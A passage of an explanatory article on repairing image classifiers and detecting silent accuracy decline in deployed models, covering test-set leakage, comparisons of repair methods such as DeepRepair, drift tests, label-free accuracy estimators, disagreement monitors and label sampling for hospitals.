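All these scores are misleading if information about the test images has influenced the repair, a problem called test-set leakage. It happens most directly when an engineer trains the network on test images, because the network may memorise them.

Leakage can also occur without such training. Suppose an engineer makes ten repaired versions of a network, all with a true accuracy of 86%, and reports the one that scores best on 5,000 test images. Chance moves each score by about half a point. If the versions made independent errors, the best of the ten would score about 86.75% on average. Versions of one network share many errors, so the real effect is smaller, but it can still matter because many repairs gain less than half a point.

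DeepRepair's experiment had both problems. Yu and colleagues drew the collected and residual failures from the same test pictures, and they chose the source model by its accuracy on the clean test images. That choice probably made the source model look slightly better than it was, which would bias a comparison on clean images against the repair. They also don't describe a validation set separate from the test images.

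You et al. criticise few-shot guided mix for such practices too. They cite interviews in which practitioners gave two reasons for not using published repair methods. The practitioners didn't trust the results, because researchers had tested the methods under different and sometimes nonstandard conditions. They also feared that a repair would harm robustness, fairness or compatibility with the old model.

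To prevent leakage, engineers need separate datasets for the original training, the repair, choosing among repaired versions (validation), and the final test. They should split the data by photograph, not by file, so that all damaged copies of one photograph end up in the same set. Similarly, all of a car's video frames of one sign should stay together, as should all of a hospital's scans of one patient.

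### Sixteen methods under the same conditions

In a comparison presented at the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering, You et al. tested 16 methods on five datasets, with a separate network for each. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), UTKFace (faces), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10S (a version of CIFAR-10 that mixes colour and greyscale pictures) and ImageNet. They first reproduced each method's published results. Then they gave half of each original test set to the repair methods, kept the other half for the final test, and used a validation set to choose the best repaired version. They ran every method three times.

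Sixteen methods and five datasets make 80 combinations, but only 63 produced usable results. In the other 17, the method crashed, didn't suit the network, or lowered accuracy by more than 10%.

Only 11 of the 63 repairs corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy, by You and colleagues' count. (Their printed scores appear to give 12.) Ten of the 11 came from model-level methods, which retrain or fine-tune the whole network. Layer-level methods change particular layers or add to them, and neuron-level methods change the weights of selected neurons. The averages were:

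| Type of method | Relative change in accuracy | Repair rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Layer-level | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Neuron-level | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

The averages make the model-level methods look better than they are, because they leave out the cases where a repair ran but ruined the network. This happened in five of the 17 unusable cases, all involving model-level methods. Editable Training, which retrains a network so that later corrections are easier, worked on only two of the five datasets. On those two, it corrected 36.49% of errors on average but introduced new errors on 12.39% of all images.

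The trade-off between correcting and breaking is easiest to see on one dataset. The CIFAR-10 network got 689 of 5,000 test images wrong, as in the road-sign example. The table converts the published rates for DeepRepair and seven neuron-level methods into numbers of images:

| Method | Repair rate | Negative flip rate | Images corrected | Images broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-REPAIR | 19.59% | 7.36% | 135 | 368 |
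| INNER | 8.85% | 1.35% | 61 | 68 |
| NeuRecover | 6.87% | 1.37% | 47 | 69 |
| Arachne | 5.42% | 0.75% | 37 | 38 |
| DeepRepair | 2.81% | 0.23% | 19 | 12 |
| CARE | 1.16% | 0.35% | 8 | 18 |
| VERE | 0.53% | 0.06% | 4 | 3 |
| GenMuNN | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Only DeepRepair and VERE corrected more image errors than they introduced. I-REPAIR had the highest repair rate in the table but also introduced by far the most errors. GenMuNN introduced none because it made almost no changes.

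No method was among the best on every property. HUDD, which retrains on images similar to typical failures, was among the best for accuracy and repair rate, but made the networks easier to attack on every dataset. INNER, which adjusts neurons so that the features of failures resemble those of correctly classified images, reduced the fairness gap on UTKFace by 33.66% but raised the attack success rate on MNIST to 99.70%.

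Most methods had little effect on fairness. The worst, a layer-level method called 3M-DNN, widened the gap by 44.06%. Arachne widened it by 11.39% on UTKFace, and *FairFLRep* (2025) also found that Arachne sometimes makes a network less fair. The absolute changes are small, because the original gap on UTKFace was only 0.02.

You et al. conclude that current repair methods suit small networks better than large ones. Apricot corrected 73.97% of an eight-layer network's errors on MNIST but only 2.62% of a 69-layer network's errors on CIFAR-10S, and it ruined the 249-layer network on ImageNet. These results don't isolate the effect of size, because each network had a different dataset and the larger networks had harder images.

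*Repairing DNN Architecture* (2023) reports a similar pattern for a different task, correcting developers' mistakes in a network's design. All the repair tools it tested failed on larger and more complicated models. A random baseline did about as well as the tools, and sometimes better.

### DeepRepair's scores

DeepRepair worked on all five datasets, which only two other model-level methods did:

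| Dataset | Source accuracy | Repair rate | Negative flip rate | Relative change in accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.90% | 22.54% | 0.37% | +0.11% | 1 h 10 min |
| UTKFace | 90.33% | 7.15% | 0.73% | −0.03% | 5 h 25 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.22% | 2.81% | 0.23% | +0.16% | 4 h 23 min |
| CIFAR-10S | 65.54% | 0.13% | 0.07% | −0.02% | 10 h 41 min |
| ImageNet | 71.70% | 4.86% | 1.02% | +0.50% | 35 h 22 min |

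Its average negative flip rate was 0.48%, well below the 1.94% average for model-level methods. On ImageNet, it corrected about 344 of 7,075 errors and broke about 255 images. This net gain of about 89 images is too large to be due to chance in the choice of test images, but the net gain of eight images on CIFAR-10 could be. DeepRepair also departs from the size pattern, correcting a larger share of errors on ImageNet than on either version of CIFAR-10.

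The negative flip rate was highest on ImageNet, but the negative flip impact was highest on MNIST, where DeepRepair caused almost one in five of the remaining errors, compared with one in 27 on ImageNet.

DeepRepair took more than four hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 13 minutes for few-shot guided mix and 19 minutes for Arachne. Apricot took 227 hours.

The published formula for the repair rate does not match the reported rates and could mislead anyone who reuses them. It divides the number of corrected images by the number of all test images. The MNIST network got only 2.1% of those images wrong, so no method could score above 2.1% by this formula, yet Apricot's score is 73.97%. If the score is instead the share of wrong images that were corrected, the accuracy after Apricot's repair should be 97.90 + 0.7397 × 2.10 − 0.39, or 99.06%. You and colleagues report this same accuracy, so all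 their repair rates must be shares of the wrong images.

The attack success rates raise the same problem. The formula counts only images that the network classifies correctly before the attack and divides by all images, so the rate can't exceed the network's accuracy. Yet after Arachne's repair, the ImageNet network's reported accuracy was 71.68% and its attack success rate was 84.60%. The relation between accuracy, repair rate and negative flips can also expose misprints. HybridRepair, which selects new images to label and train on, has a printed negative flip rate of 34.27% and a final accuracy of 65.10% on CIFAR-10S. Both figures can be right only if it corrected about 98% of the original errors.

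DeepRepair scored much lower in the study by You and colleagues than in its original experiment, but the two experiments repaired different kinds of errors. The original used damaged images, with one kind of damage at a time. You and colleagues repaired errors on ordinary, undamaged pictures. These errors have many causes, such as an unusual pose or a confusing background, and no common look that style transfer could copy. The study therefore doesn't test DeepRepair's original claim, so the low scores aren't a failed replication. They do show how little to expect from the method when the failures have no visible damage in common.

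The study also doesn't settle whether DeepRepair is better than plain AugMix, because AugMix wasn't among the 16 methods.

### Combining the old and new networks

Since repairs make the network misclassify some images it previously got right, You et al. also tried keeping the source model and combining its predictions with those of the repaired network. They tested five ways of doing this and consider the approach promising.

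Two of the five use voting. Hard voting takes the most frequent label. Soft voting averages the two networks' class probabilities, as diffusion-driven adaptation does for a damaged image and its restored copy. Suppose there are two classes, and all three of these images show stop signs:

| Image | Source model: "stop sign" | Repaired network: "stop sign" | Average | Effect of soft voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
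| Clear sign | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65, right | Prevents a negative flip |
| Foggy sign | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.58, right | Keeps the correction |
| Another foggy sign | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40, wrong | Loses the correction |

Soft voting loses a correction when the source model is confidently wrong. This is a particular danger under distribution shift, because networks tend to be overconfident on damaged images.

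The other three methods use each network's uncertainty about the image. Raw probabilities are a poor measure of uncertainty because one network may be more confident than the other about everything. To correct for this, temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a constant, T, before turning them into probabilities. If the scores for two classes differ by 2, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 with T = 1, and 0.73 and 0.27 with T = 2. Dropout, which switches off random neurons, and perturbation, which slightly alters the image, can also be used to estimate uncertainty by checking how much the answers vary.

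The table of corrections and flips shows the highest accuracy that choosing between the two networks could achieve. In the road-sign example, both networks misclassify the same 655 images, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would classify only 4,345 images correctly, or 86.9%, compared with 86.22% for the source model alone. The operator would have to store and run both networks to get even part of this gain.

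Other methods reduce negative flips with a single network. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) blends the old and new weights. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes methods that train the new model partly to imitate the old one, including one that starts from an explicit limit on the negative flip rate. Its own method addresses a related problem, in which models that answer questions about images can lose correct answers when they learn to decline unanswerable questions. The method keeps the answering model and adds only the option to abstain, with a threshold chosen on held-out images to limit how many correct answers are lost.

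### A test protocol

An engineer repairing the road-sign classifier for fog could test the result as follows:

1. **Separate the data first.** Divide the labelled foggy photographs into repair, validation and test sets, with all pictures of one physical sign in the same set. Decide in advance how many negative flips are acceptable and which errors are not, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit.
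2. **Test on unseen failures.** Measure the repair rate on the source model's errors in the foggy test set. With 100 such errors, a repair rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and with 1,000, about three. *EvalRx* (2026), which covers the repair of large general-purpose models, reports that small numbers of examples per type of failure make genuine improvements hard to confirm.
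3. **Count negative flips.** Run both networks on all the foggy test images, including those the source model got right, and on clear ones. Report the flips for each class as well as the total.
4. **Try other shifts.** Test the repaired network on snow, darkness and blur, and on real photographs from another region. Repeat all the tests before applying the same repair to another network, as *EvalRx* also recommends.
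5. **Compare with plain AugMix.** Fine-tune the source model with AugMix on the same images and with the same computing budget, and tune its learning rate as carefully as the repair method's. Run both at least three times. If the difference between them is no larger than the spread between runs, the failures have added nothing measurable.
6. **Check attacks and groups where they matter.** Compare the attack success rate before and after the repair if someone could tamper with the signs. For a medical classifier, compare the fairness gap between groups of patients.
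7. **Add up the cost.** Include the labelling of failures, the hours of computing, and any extra memory or delay for each image in use.
8. **Weight the results by how often each condition occurs.** Suppose the repair raises accuracy by ten points in fog and lowers it by half a point in clear weather. If fog affects a share f of the images, the overall change is 10f − 0.5(1 − f) points. This is positive only if f is above 4.8%, so on a route with less fog than that, the repaired network would make more errors than the one it replaced.

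## Noticing a decline when no labels arrive

DeepRepair starts from 1,000 images already identified as failures, but engineers running a deployed network first have to discover that it is failing. Silent degradation is a fall in accuracy that goes unnoticed because correct labels are missing or late.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banking, online retail and technology for *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*. Six groups recorded statistics about their models' predictions and five about the inputs, but only four measured outcomes such as sales or prevented losses. When the statistics change, teams often can't tell whether accuracy has fallen. The label-free methods below are meant to detect such a fall, but they all rely on assumptions about the shift, because unlabelled images cannot reveal concept shift.

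### Comparing old and new inputs

A drift test measures how far the incoming data differ from a reference set, usually data held out from training. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares the two sets on one number per image. At each possible value of that number, it compares the shares of reference and new images that fall below the value, and it takes the largest gap. With n new images and a much larger reference set, chance alone produces a gap above 1.36/√n in about 5% of tests.

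Suppose a monitor for the road-sign classifier records the average brightness of each photograph. In the reference set, brightness is normally distributed with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 30. In a sunny week the mean rises to 150. The largest gap is then 0.38, above the limit of 0.096 for 200 photographs, so the monitor raises an alarm. The next week the weather is ordinary, but a failing sensor adds random noise to every pixel. Some pixels become brighter and others darker, so the average brightness hardly changes and the monitor raises no alarm.

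Yet noise reduces a network's accuracy far more than a change in brightness does, as AllConvNet's results on CIFAR-10-C showed. A test on the differences between neighbouring pixels would detect the noise, but the engineers would have to think of that test beforehand.

Tests on the network's outputs or on whole images avoid this choice, but they can also miss a decline. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 are less accurate on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of pictures in the same classes. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, ran several drift tests on samples of 50 of these pictures, with the false alarm rate set to 10%. A test on the network's outputs raised an alarm in 12% of trials, and three tests that compare the old and new data more directly did so in only 4% or 5%, which is no better than chance.

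False alarms add up when a monitor runs every day. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a table of census records with 14 features. He drew every daily batch from the reference data, so every alarm was false. The population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring, sorts each feature into ten bins and adds up (q − p) × ln(q/p), where p and q are a bin's shares in the old and new data. The usual alarm threshold is 0.2. The table gives the average number of days with a false alarm:

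| Records per day | PSI | KS test | Classifier trained to tell old from new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Chance explains the PSI result. With ten bins and n records, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 9/n, which is 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for 200. With 50 records, at least one of 14 features will therefore nearly always exceed 0.2.

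The KS result is harder to believe. If each of 14 independent features has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there should be at least one false alarm on about 15 of the 30 days. Singh writes that a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, greatly reduces false alarms, but the published counts are identical with and without it. The evidence against PSI on small batches is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the KS test.

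Even correct alarms may do harm if they trigger an automatic response. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) studied models that keep learning from a stream of data. The number of correct alarms correlated significantly with the model's error in 14 of 29 configurations, and in 12 of these, error was higher when there were more correct alarms. This is weak evidence, because the result changed considerably under a different rule for which alarms count as correct.

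### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A drift test measures how much the data has changed, but engineers want an estimate of the network's accuracy. The simplest accuracy estimator averages the network's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its chosen class. Networks are often overconfident on damaged images, so this average is usually higher than the true accuracy.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which works as follows:

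1. Run the network on labelled validation images of the original kind and record its confidence on each.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of images below it equals the network's error rate on these images.
3. In use, count the share of unlabelled images above the threshold. This is the estimated accuracy.

Suppose the network gets eight of ten validation images right. Any threshold between the second- and third-lowest confidence will do, so the engineers choose 0.65. They then apply it to two batches of foggy images:

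| Images | Confidences | Above 0.65 | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.72, 0.60, 0.45 | 8 | 8 |
| Light fog | 0.96, 0.91, 0.88, 0.79, 0.70, 0.62, 0.58, 0.51, 0.44, 0.40 | 5 | 5 |
| Thick fog | 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.75, 0.70, 0.52 | 9 | 5 |

In light fog, the network becomes less confident as it becomes less accurate, and ATC correctly estimates its accuracy at 50%. Averaging the confidences would have given 68%. In thick fog, the network is just as inaccurate but remains confident, perhaps because it classifies every pale shape as a speed limit sign. ATC then estimates 90%, so the engineers see no decline.

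ATC's accuracy estimate can be correct even if some confident answers are wrong, as long as an equal number of uncertain answers are right. In a simple model with one reliable feature and one misleading one, Garg and colleagues prove that the estimate stays correct when the shift changes how misleading the second feature is. If the shift instead removes the most clear-cut examples of each class, ATC overestimates accuracy.

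Another estimator uses agreement between models. Engineers train a second network on the same data with different random choices, and the share of new images on which the two disagree is the estimated error rate. If they disagree on 12 of 100 foggy signs, the estimate is 12%. This is also too low when fog leads both networks to the same wrong answer. Garg and colleagues compared the estimators on many shifted datasets. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after adjusting the networks' confidence on the original data:

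| Shift | Average confidence | Agreement of two networks | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 11.91 | 6.55 | 4.25 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.51 | 6.32 | 2.53 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 6.23 | 2.17 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.11 | 23.53 | 14.49 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 29.87 | 29.56 | 20.12 |

In the last two rows, the classes are broad groups, and the test images show members of each group that were absent from training. ATC is the most accurate method in every row, but in these two its estimates are off by 14 to 20 points. With an error of about four points, as on CIFAR-10 corruptions, an estimate can reveal a fall from 93% to 43% but can't reliably reveal one from 93% to 88%.

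### Looking for models that disagree

Disagreement monitors test whether models that agree on the original data could give different answers on the new data. They don't estimate accuracy. Suppose one classifier recognises stop signs by their shape and another by their colour. Both are right in clear daylight. Under orange street lamps, the colours change and the classifiers disagree, so their success in daylight no longer shows that either is right. Bright sunshine also changes the images, but the classifiers still agree, so there is no reason for an alarm.

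Nguyen and colleagues built Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M) on this idea. Training many separate networks would be expensive, so D3M varies only the last layer:

1. Train the network with a last layer that gives a mean and a variance for each class score instead of a single value. The deployed network's answer comes from averaging over these possible scores.
2. Take a random batch of unlabelled images held out from training. Draw many alternative sets of answers by sampling scores and then labels. For each set, compute the share of images on which it differs from the deployed network's answers, and record the largest share.
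3. Repeat step 2 many times to learn how large this maximum usually is on familiar images.
4. In use, compute the same maximum for each new batch. Raise an alarm if it lies in the top α of the recorded values, where α is the chosen false alarm rate.

Suppose each batch contains 50 images and the largest disagreement on familiar batches is below 12% in nine cases out of ten. With α = 10%, a foggy batch whose largest disagreement is nine images, or 18%, triggers an alarm. A batch of bright but easy photographs should stay below 12%. Steps 2 and 4 must use the same settings. If the sampling is too loose, D3M detects every decline but also raises constant false alarms.

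The guarantees cover an idealised version of the monitor for two classes. This version finds the model that disagrees most with the deployed network by searching all models of a given type that are accurate on the original data, instead of sampling. If no such model disagrees more on the new data than on the old, the false alarm rate is at most α plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the amount of training data. If the maximum disagreement is higher on the new data, the monitor detects this with high probability once it has enough images. The monitor fails when accuracy is in doubt but the maximum disagreement has not risen, because the detection rate then stays near α however many images arrive. A more accurate network makes this case less likely.

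These results assume that the correct label for each input stays the same. They also don't establish that more disagreement means lower accuracy. The printed proof of that link requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the network's original error rate and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. But disagreement between two models is itself an event, so its probability can't rise by more than κ, and no real shift can meet the condition. An alarm from D3M therefore means that the training data no longer support the network's answers, but it doesn't prove that the answers have become worse.

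The experiments are more encouraging. Nguyen and colleagues measured how often each monitor detected a known decline on CIFAR-10.1 and on the Camelyon17 tissue slides, with α at 10%:

| Monitor | CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | CIFAR-10.1, 50 images | Camelyon17, 10 images | Camelyon17, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift test on the outputs | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |
| Several separately trained networks | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% |
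| Detectron | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| D3M | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |

Detectron, an earlier disagreement monitor, did about as well as D3M, but unlike D3M, it has to fine-tune networks during use and needs the original training data to do so. D3M's results varied more, however. On heart disease records from different hospitals, it detected the decline from 50 patients in 69% of trials on average, with a standard deviation of 33 points between runs.

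D3M raised few alarms on a harmless shift, in which a model trained on hospital records from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy on later records. A model trained on younger adults lost accuracy on older patients, and all the monitors detected the decline. An engineer who checks every day at α = 10% should still expect a false alarm about every ten days.

### Separating a changed population from a faulty pipeline

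Engineers can't tell from an alarm alone what to repair. In the music-streaming example, a fall in recorded listening could come from the customers or from the database. In their October 2026 work on counterfactual model testing, Leest and colleagues show that an accuracy estimate is also wrong if it is based on the wrong cause.

They compared two estimators. Importance weighting gives more weight to labelled past customers who resemble the current ones, which suits a change in the population. Optimal transport matches the current records to past ones and keeps the past labels, which suits a recording fault. The table gives the error in the estimated F1 score, a measure between 0 and 1 that combines how many departing customers the model finds with how many of its warnings are right:

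| What changed | Assuming no decline | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed database operation | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for one cause, but both did worse than assuming no decline when the causes occurred together. The new method reproduces the two changes separately on labelled past data:

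1. Use the pipeline's logs to find out what has gone wrong, such as how many database operations failed or how old the stored values are.
2. Introduce the same faults into the labelled past records. If 60% of ages are now missing, delete ages at the same rate and fill the gaps as the live system does.
3. Reweight these records to match the current population, using only features that the faults have not affected.
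4. Run the model and compare its predictions with the known labels. This estimates its current performance.
5. Run the test again with one fault removed. The difference estimates what repairing that fault would gain.

In the streaming example with missing data, the estimated F1 score was off by an average of 11.2 points when the researchers assumed no decline, 9.9 with importance weighting and 6.8 with the new method. The new method's estimate of the gain from a repair was off by an average of 1.6 points, compared with 2.4 when the researchers reproduced only the fault and ignored the change in population.

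They then simulated 12 weeks of service with five faults and labels that arrived 37 days late. In week 6, a large share of the customer profiles failed to load, but fixing this would have helped little. Correcting a smaller-looking error in the payment data would have helped the most. In week 12, refreshing out-of-date listening records lowered the F1 score. The method also missed a sharp decline in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled.

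All the faults were simulated, the data were tabular, and the main experiments assumed that engineers had already identified every fault. But image systems have similar faults. If a software update makes a camera compress its pictures more strongly, engineers can compress their labelled photographs in the same way and measure the drop in performance directly. A smeared lens leaves no entry in a log, so engineers would have to notice it by other means.

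### When the monitored network is adapting

Test-time adaptation changes the very outputs that many monitors rely on. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, designed a monitor for this case. It calls an image uncertain if one minus the network's confidence exceeds a threshold, and it uses the approximate bound

error rate in use ≥ share of uncertain images in use − share of original images that are uncertain but right

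The monitor raises an alarm when this lower bound on the error rate exceeds the original error rate plus a tolerance, after allowing for chance. Suppose the original error rate is 10%, the tolerance is 5 points, and 4% of the original images were uncertain but right. If 25% of incoming images are uncertain, the error rate must be at least 21% (25% minus 4%), which is above the 15% threshold, so the monitor raises an alarm.

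After Tent has run for a while, the share of uncertain images may fall to 12% even though the network is no more accurate, because Tent lowers the entropy of the network's predictions. The bound then drops to 8% and the alarm stops. Schirmer and colleagues therefore choose a new threshold after every update by running the adapted network on 1,000 labelled images of the original kind.

In tests with four adaptation methods, the monitor raised no alarm on undamaged ImageNet pictures and raised one within 25 batches under severe noise. In another test, a very high learning rate made Tent collapse. The network soon assigned every image to the same class, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards. Confidence was a poor signal for methods that adapt only the last layer, so the monitor had to use distances between features instead.

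The monitor keeps the chance of any false alarm over the whole stream below a set limit, 20% in these experiments. This guarantee assumes that, compared with the original images, the share of uncertain but correct answers grows no more than the share of confident but wrong ones. Checking this assumption requires labels. It usually held in the experiments, but it failed throughout the stream for an unadapted network under severe noise.

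In October 2026, Han, Li and colleagues, in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied time-series forecasting systems that use the same errors both to adapt and to monitor themselves. In these systems, a frozen model predicts the next 96 values, and a small adapter corrects the forecast as the true values arrive. The monitor works like a gambler who starts with one coin and bets that new errors will be unusual compared with earlier ones. It raises an alarm if the gambler reaches 20 coins, because the chance of ever doing so is at most 5% if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

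Forecast errors break this assumption in two ways. Two consecutive 96-step forecasts share 95 of their target values, so one unusual value affects 96 scores in a row. In a simulation with no real change, this overlap raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. Adaptation also causes false alarms, even without the overlap. While the adapter was still estimating the noise level, its error scores drifted upwards, and the monitor raised a false alarm in all 60 runs. With the noise estimate fixed, false alarms occurred in one to three runs.

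On real data, the frozen models' errors also set off the alarm, so adaptation isn't the only cause. But adaptation can also hide a real change. Another detector flagged a lasting change in the data within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs when it monitored the frozen model's errors, and in none when it monitored the adapter's.

Delayed labels also removed the adapter's apparent benefit. When the true values arrived immediately, which is impossible in practice, the adapter beat the frozen model in 12 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. Under two realistic schedules, it did worse than the frozen model in 29 of 30 comparisons, and its median error was 34% higher under one schedule and 60% higher under the other. A different adapter improved forecasts on all 12 combinations that excluded weather data, so the poor results may be specific to the first adapter's design.

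Only part of this carries over to image networks. Tent and similar methods don't use labels, so late labels cannot undo their gains in the same way. Separate photographs don't share targets, although neighbouring video frames of one sign are far from exchangeable. The risk that adaptation will stop a monitor from raising an alarm does carry over, as Tent's effect on the uncertainty threshold shows. A sensible precaution is to keep a frozen copy of the source model and monitor it alongside the adapted one. Monitoring the frozen copy can reveal a shift that adaptation has hidden, but the adapted network still needs its own check for collapse.

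A few labels make that check much easier. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, took a network trained on photographs and tested it on other styles of picture. When the images arrived grouped by class, replacing the normalisation statistics and averaging over mirrored copies lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 22.6%. Labelling a few images per batch and using them to choose between the adapted and unadapted predictions gave 51.3%, about the same as without adaptation.

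### Labelling a small random sample

The cheapest reliable monitor may be a person who labels a small random sample of incoming images. The number of labels depends on the size of the fall, the acceptable rate of false alarms and the required chance of detection. If p₀ is the old accuracy and p₁ the new one, a standard approximation gives

n = [(a√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here a is 1.645 for a 5% false alarm rate, and b is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detection. For a fall from 93% to 88%, the two square roots are 0.255 and 0.325, so n = [(0.420 + 0.273) / 0.05]², or about 193 labels. At 93% accuracy, the engineers would expect 13 or 14 errors among these images, and at 88% about 23. They should raise an alarm at 20 or more. Stricter requirements and smaller falls need more labels:

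| Fall in accuracy | False alarm rate | Chance of detection | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% to 88% | 5% | 80% | 193 |
| 93% to 88% | 5% | 90% | 280 |
| 93% to 88% | 1% | 90% | 409 |
| 93% to 92% | 5% | 80% | 4,200 |

The false alarm rates apply to each check, so with one sample a week, a 5% rate means two or three false alarms a year, and a 1% rate means about one every two years. Engineers who want to check after every new label need a wider margin, such as the one provided by the confidence sequences that Schirmer and colleagues use, which remain valid however often somebody checks.

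The sample must be random. If engineers label only the images that drivers complain about, they will overestimate the error rate, and more labels will only make them more sure of the wrong figure. They can still label difficult images more often if they correct for this when estimating the error rate. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends a method of this kind because plain random sampling uses most of the labels on correct answers when errors are rare. Suppose the network is confident on 9,000 images and uncertain on 1,000, and the engineers label 100 from each group. If they find 2 errors among the confident images and 40 among the uncertain ones, they estimate 180 errors in the first group and 400 in the second, or 5.8% of all 10,000 images. Without the correction, they would estimate 21%, from 42 errors in 200 labels.

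Detecting a decline takes far fewer labels than repairing it. At 88% accuracy, the 193 labels would yield about 23 failures, while collecting the 1,000 failures that DeepRepair used would take about 8,300 labels.

An overall sample can also miss a severe failure in a rare condition. If 5% of photographs are foggy and accuracy in fog falls from 93% to 43%, overall accuracy falls by only 2.5 points, and detecting that drop takes about 710 labels. If the engineers sample the foggy photographs separately, 12 labels are enough, because three or more errors among them would occur less than 5% of the time at 93% accuracy and more than 99% of the time at 43%.

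## Silent decline in hospitals and the rules for updating a model

In a hospital, the correct label for a scan may come from a biopsy weeks later, or never come because nobody saw a reason to take one. Confirmed tumours also accumulate slowly. If a network checks 500 scans a week for tumours and 2% of the patients have one, only ten patients a week can be used to measure the share of tumours it finds. By the sample-size formula for monitoring, detecting a fall in this share from 93% to 88% takes about 193 confirmed tumours, or 19 weeks of scans. In that time the network would miss about ten tumours that it would have found before the decline.

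### Decline over time and failure at a new hospital

In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) distinguish two ways in which medical data can stop matching a model. The model may move to a hospital with different patients, equipment or practices, or it may stay in one hospital while these things change around it. Only the second is a decline during use, because a model that does badly on its first day at a new hospital was never accurate there. It has failed external validation, which is a test on data from outside the place where it was developed. The tests of restyling on tissue slides and ultrasound images were also external validation, because the new images came from other hospitals or devices. A hospital shouldn't install a model that fails external validation, but if a model declines after it is installed, the hospital has to find out what changed.

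Much of the evidence on decline over time comes from models that predict outcomes from patient records, not from image classifiers. Guan and colleagues describe three long studies:

| Models | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models of acute kidney injury | Nine years | The models still ranked patients by risk about as well, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the actual rates |
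| Four models of death in hospital, used at emergency admission | 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland, 2016–2018 | The models remained effective for over a year but gradually declined |
| Five models of risk in cardiac surgery | UK operations, 2012–2019 | Performance fell as the patient data and the importance of different variables changed |

These studies used records with known outcomes. They show that models perform worse over time, but not how long a hospital would take to notice or what it would do next. The Maryland study also found that ten-fold cross-validation, a standard test before deployment, is a poor guide to long-term reliability. The method repeatedly trains a model on nine-tenths of a dataset and tests it on the rest. If all the records come from the same period, it can't measure how the model will perform in the next one.

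In the kidney study, a hospital that tracked only how well the models ranked patients would have seen no problem. Guan and colleagues give a simple example of how this can happen, in which a model learns from patients with a 10% rate of sepsis and then serves patients with a 20% rate. If only the rate has changed, this is label shift. Every patient's odds of sepsis are then (0.20/0.80) / (0.10/0.90) = 2.25 times higher than the model predicts:

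| Patient | Predicted risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% |
| B | 40% | 60% |
| C | 80% | 90% |

The model still ranks the patients correctly. But if doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 50%, they won't treat patient B. Multiplying the predicted odds by 2.25 corrects all three predictions without retraining. In the kidney study, however, the relation between the predictors and the outcome had also changed, and a single multiplier can't correct that.

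A model can also change while its inputs stay the same. In one study that Guan and colleagues cite, researchers gave GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, questions from a radiology training exam and repeated them several months later. Its answers differed 25.5% of the time. A drift test on the inputs would not have detected this, because the questions were the same. Some of the difference may be chance, since a language model can answer the same question differently on the same day, and a different answer isn't always worse. Still, a hospital that uses a model over the internet should keep a fixed set of test cases and rerun them regularly, because the supplier may change the model.

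### What organisations measure

Missing labels are also a problem outside medicine. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 publications, including industry blogs and white papers. They write that correct labels are often unavailable while a system is running, so engineers track changes in the inputs and predictions as a substitute for accuracy. The focus groups of practitioners gave similar accounts.

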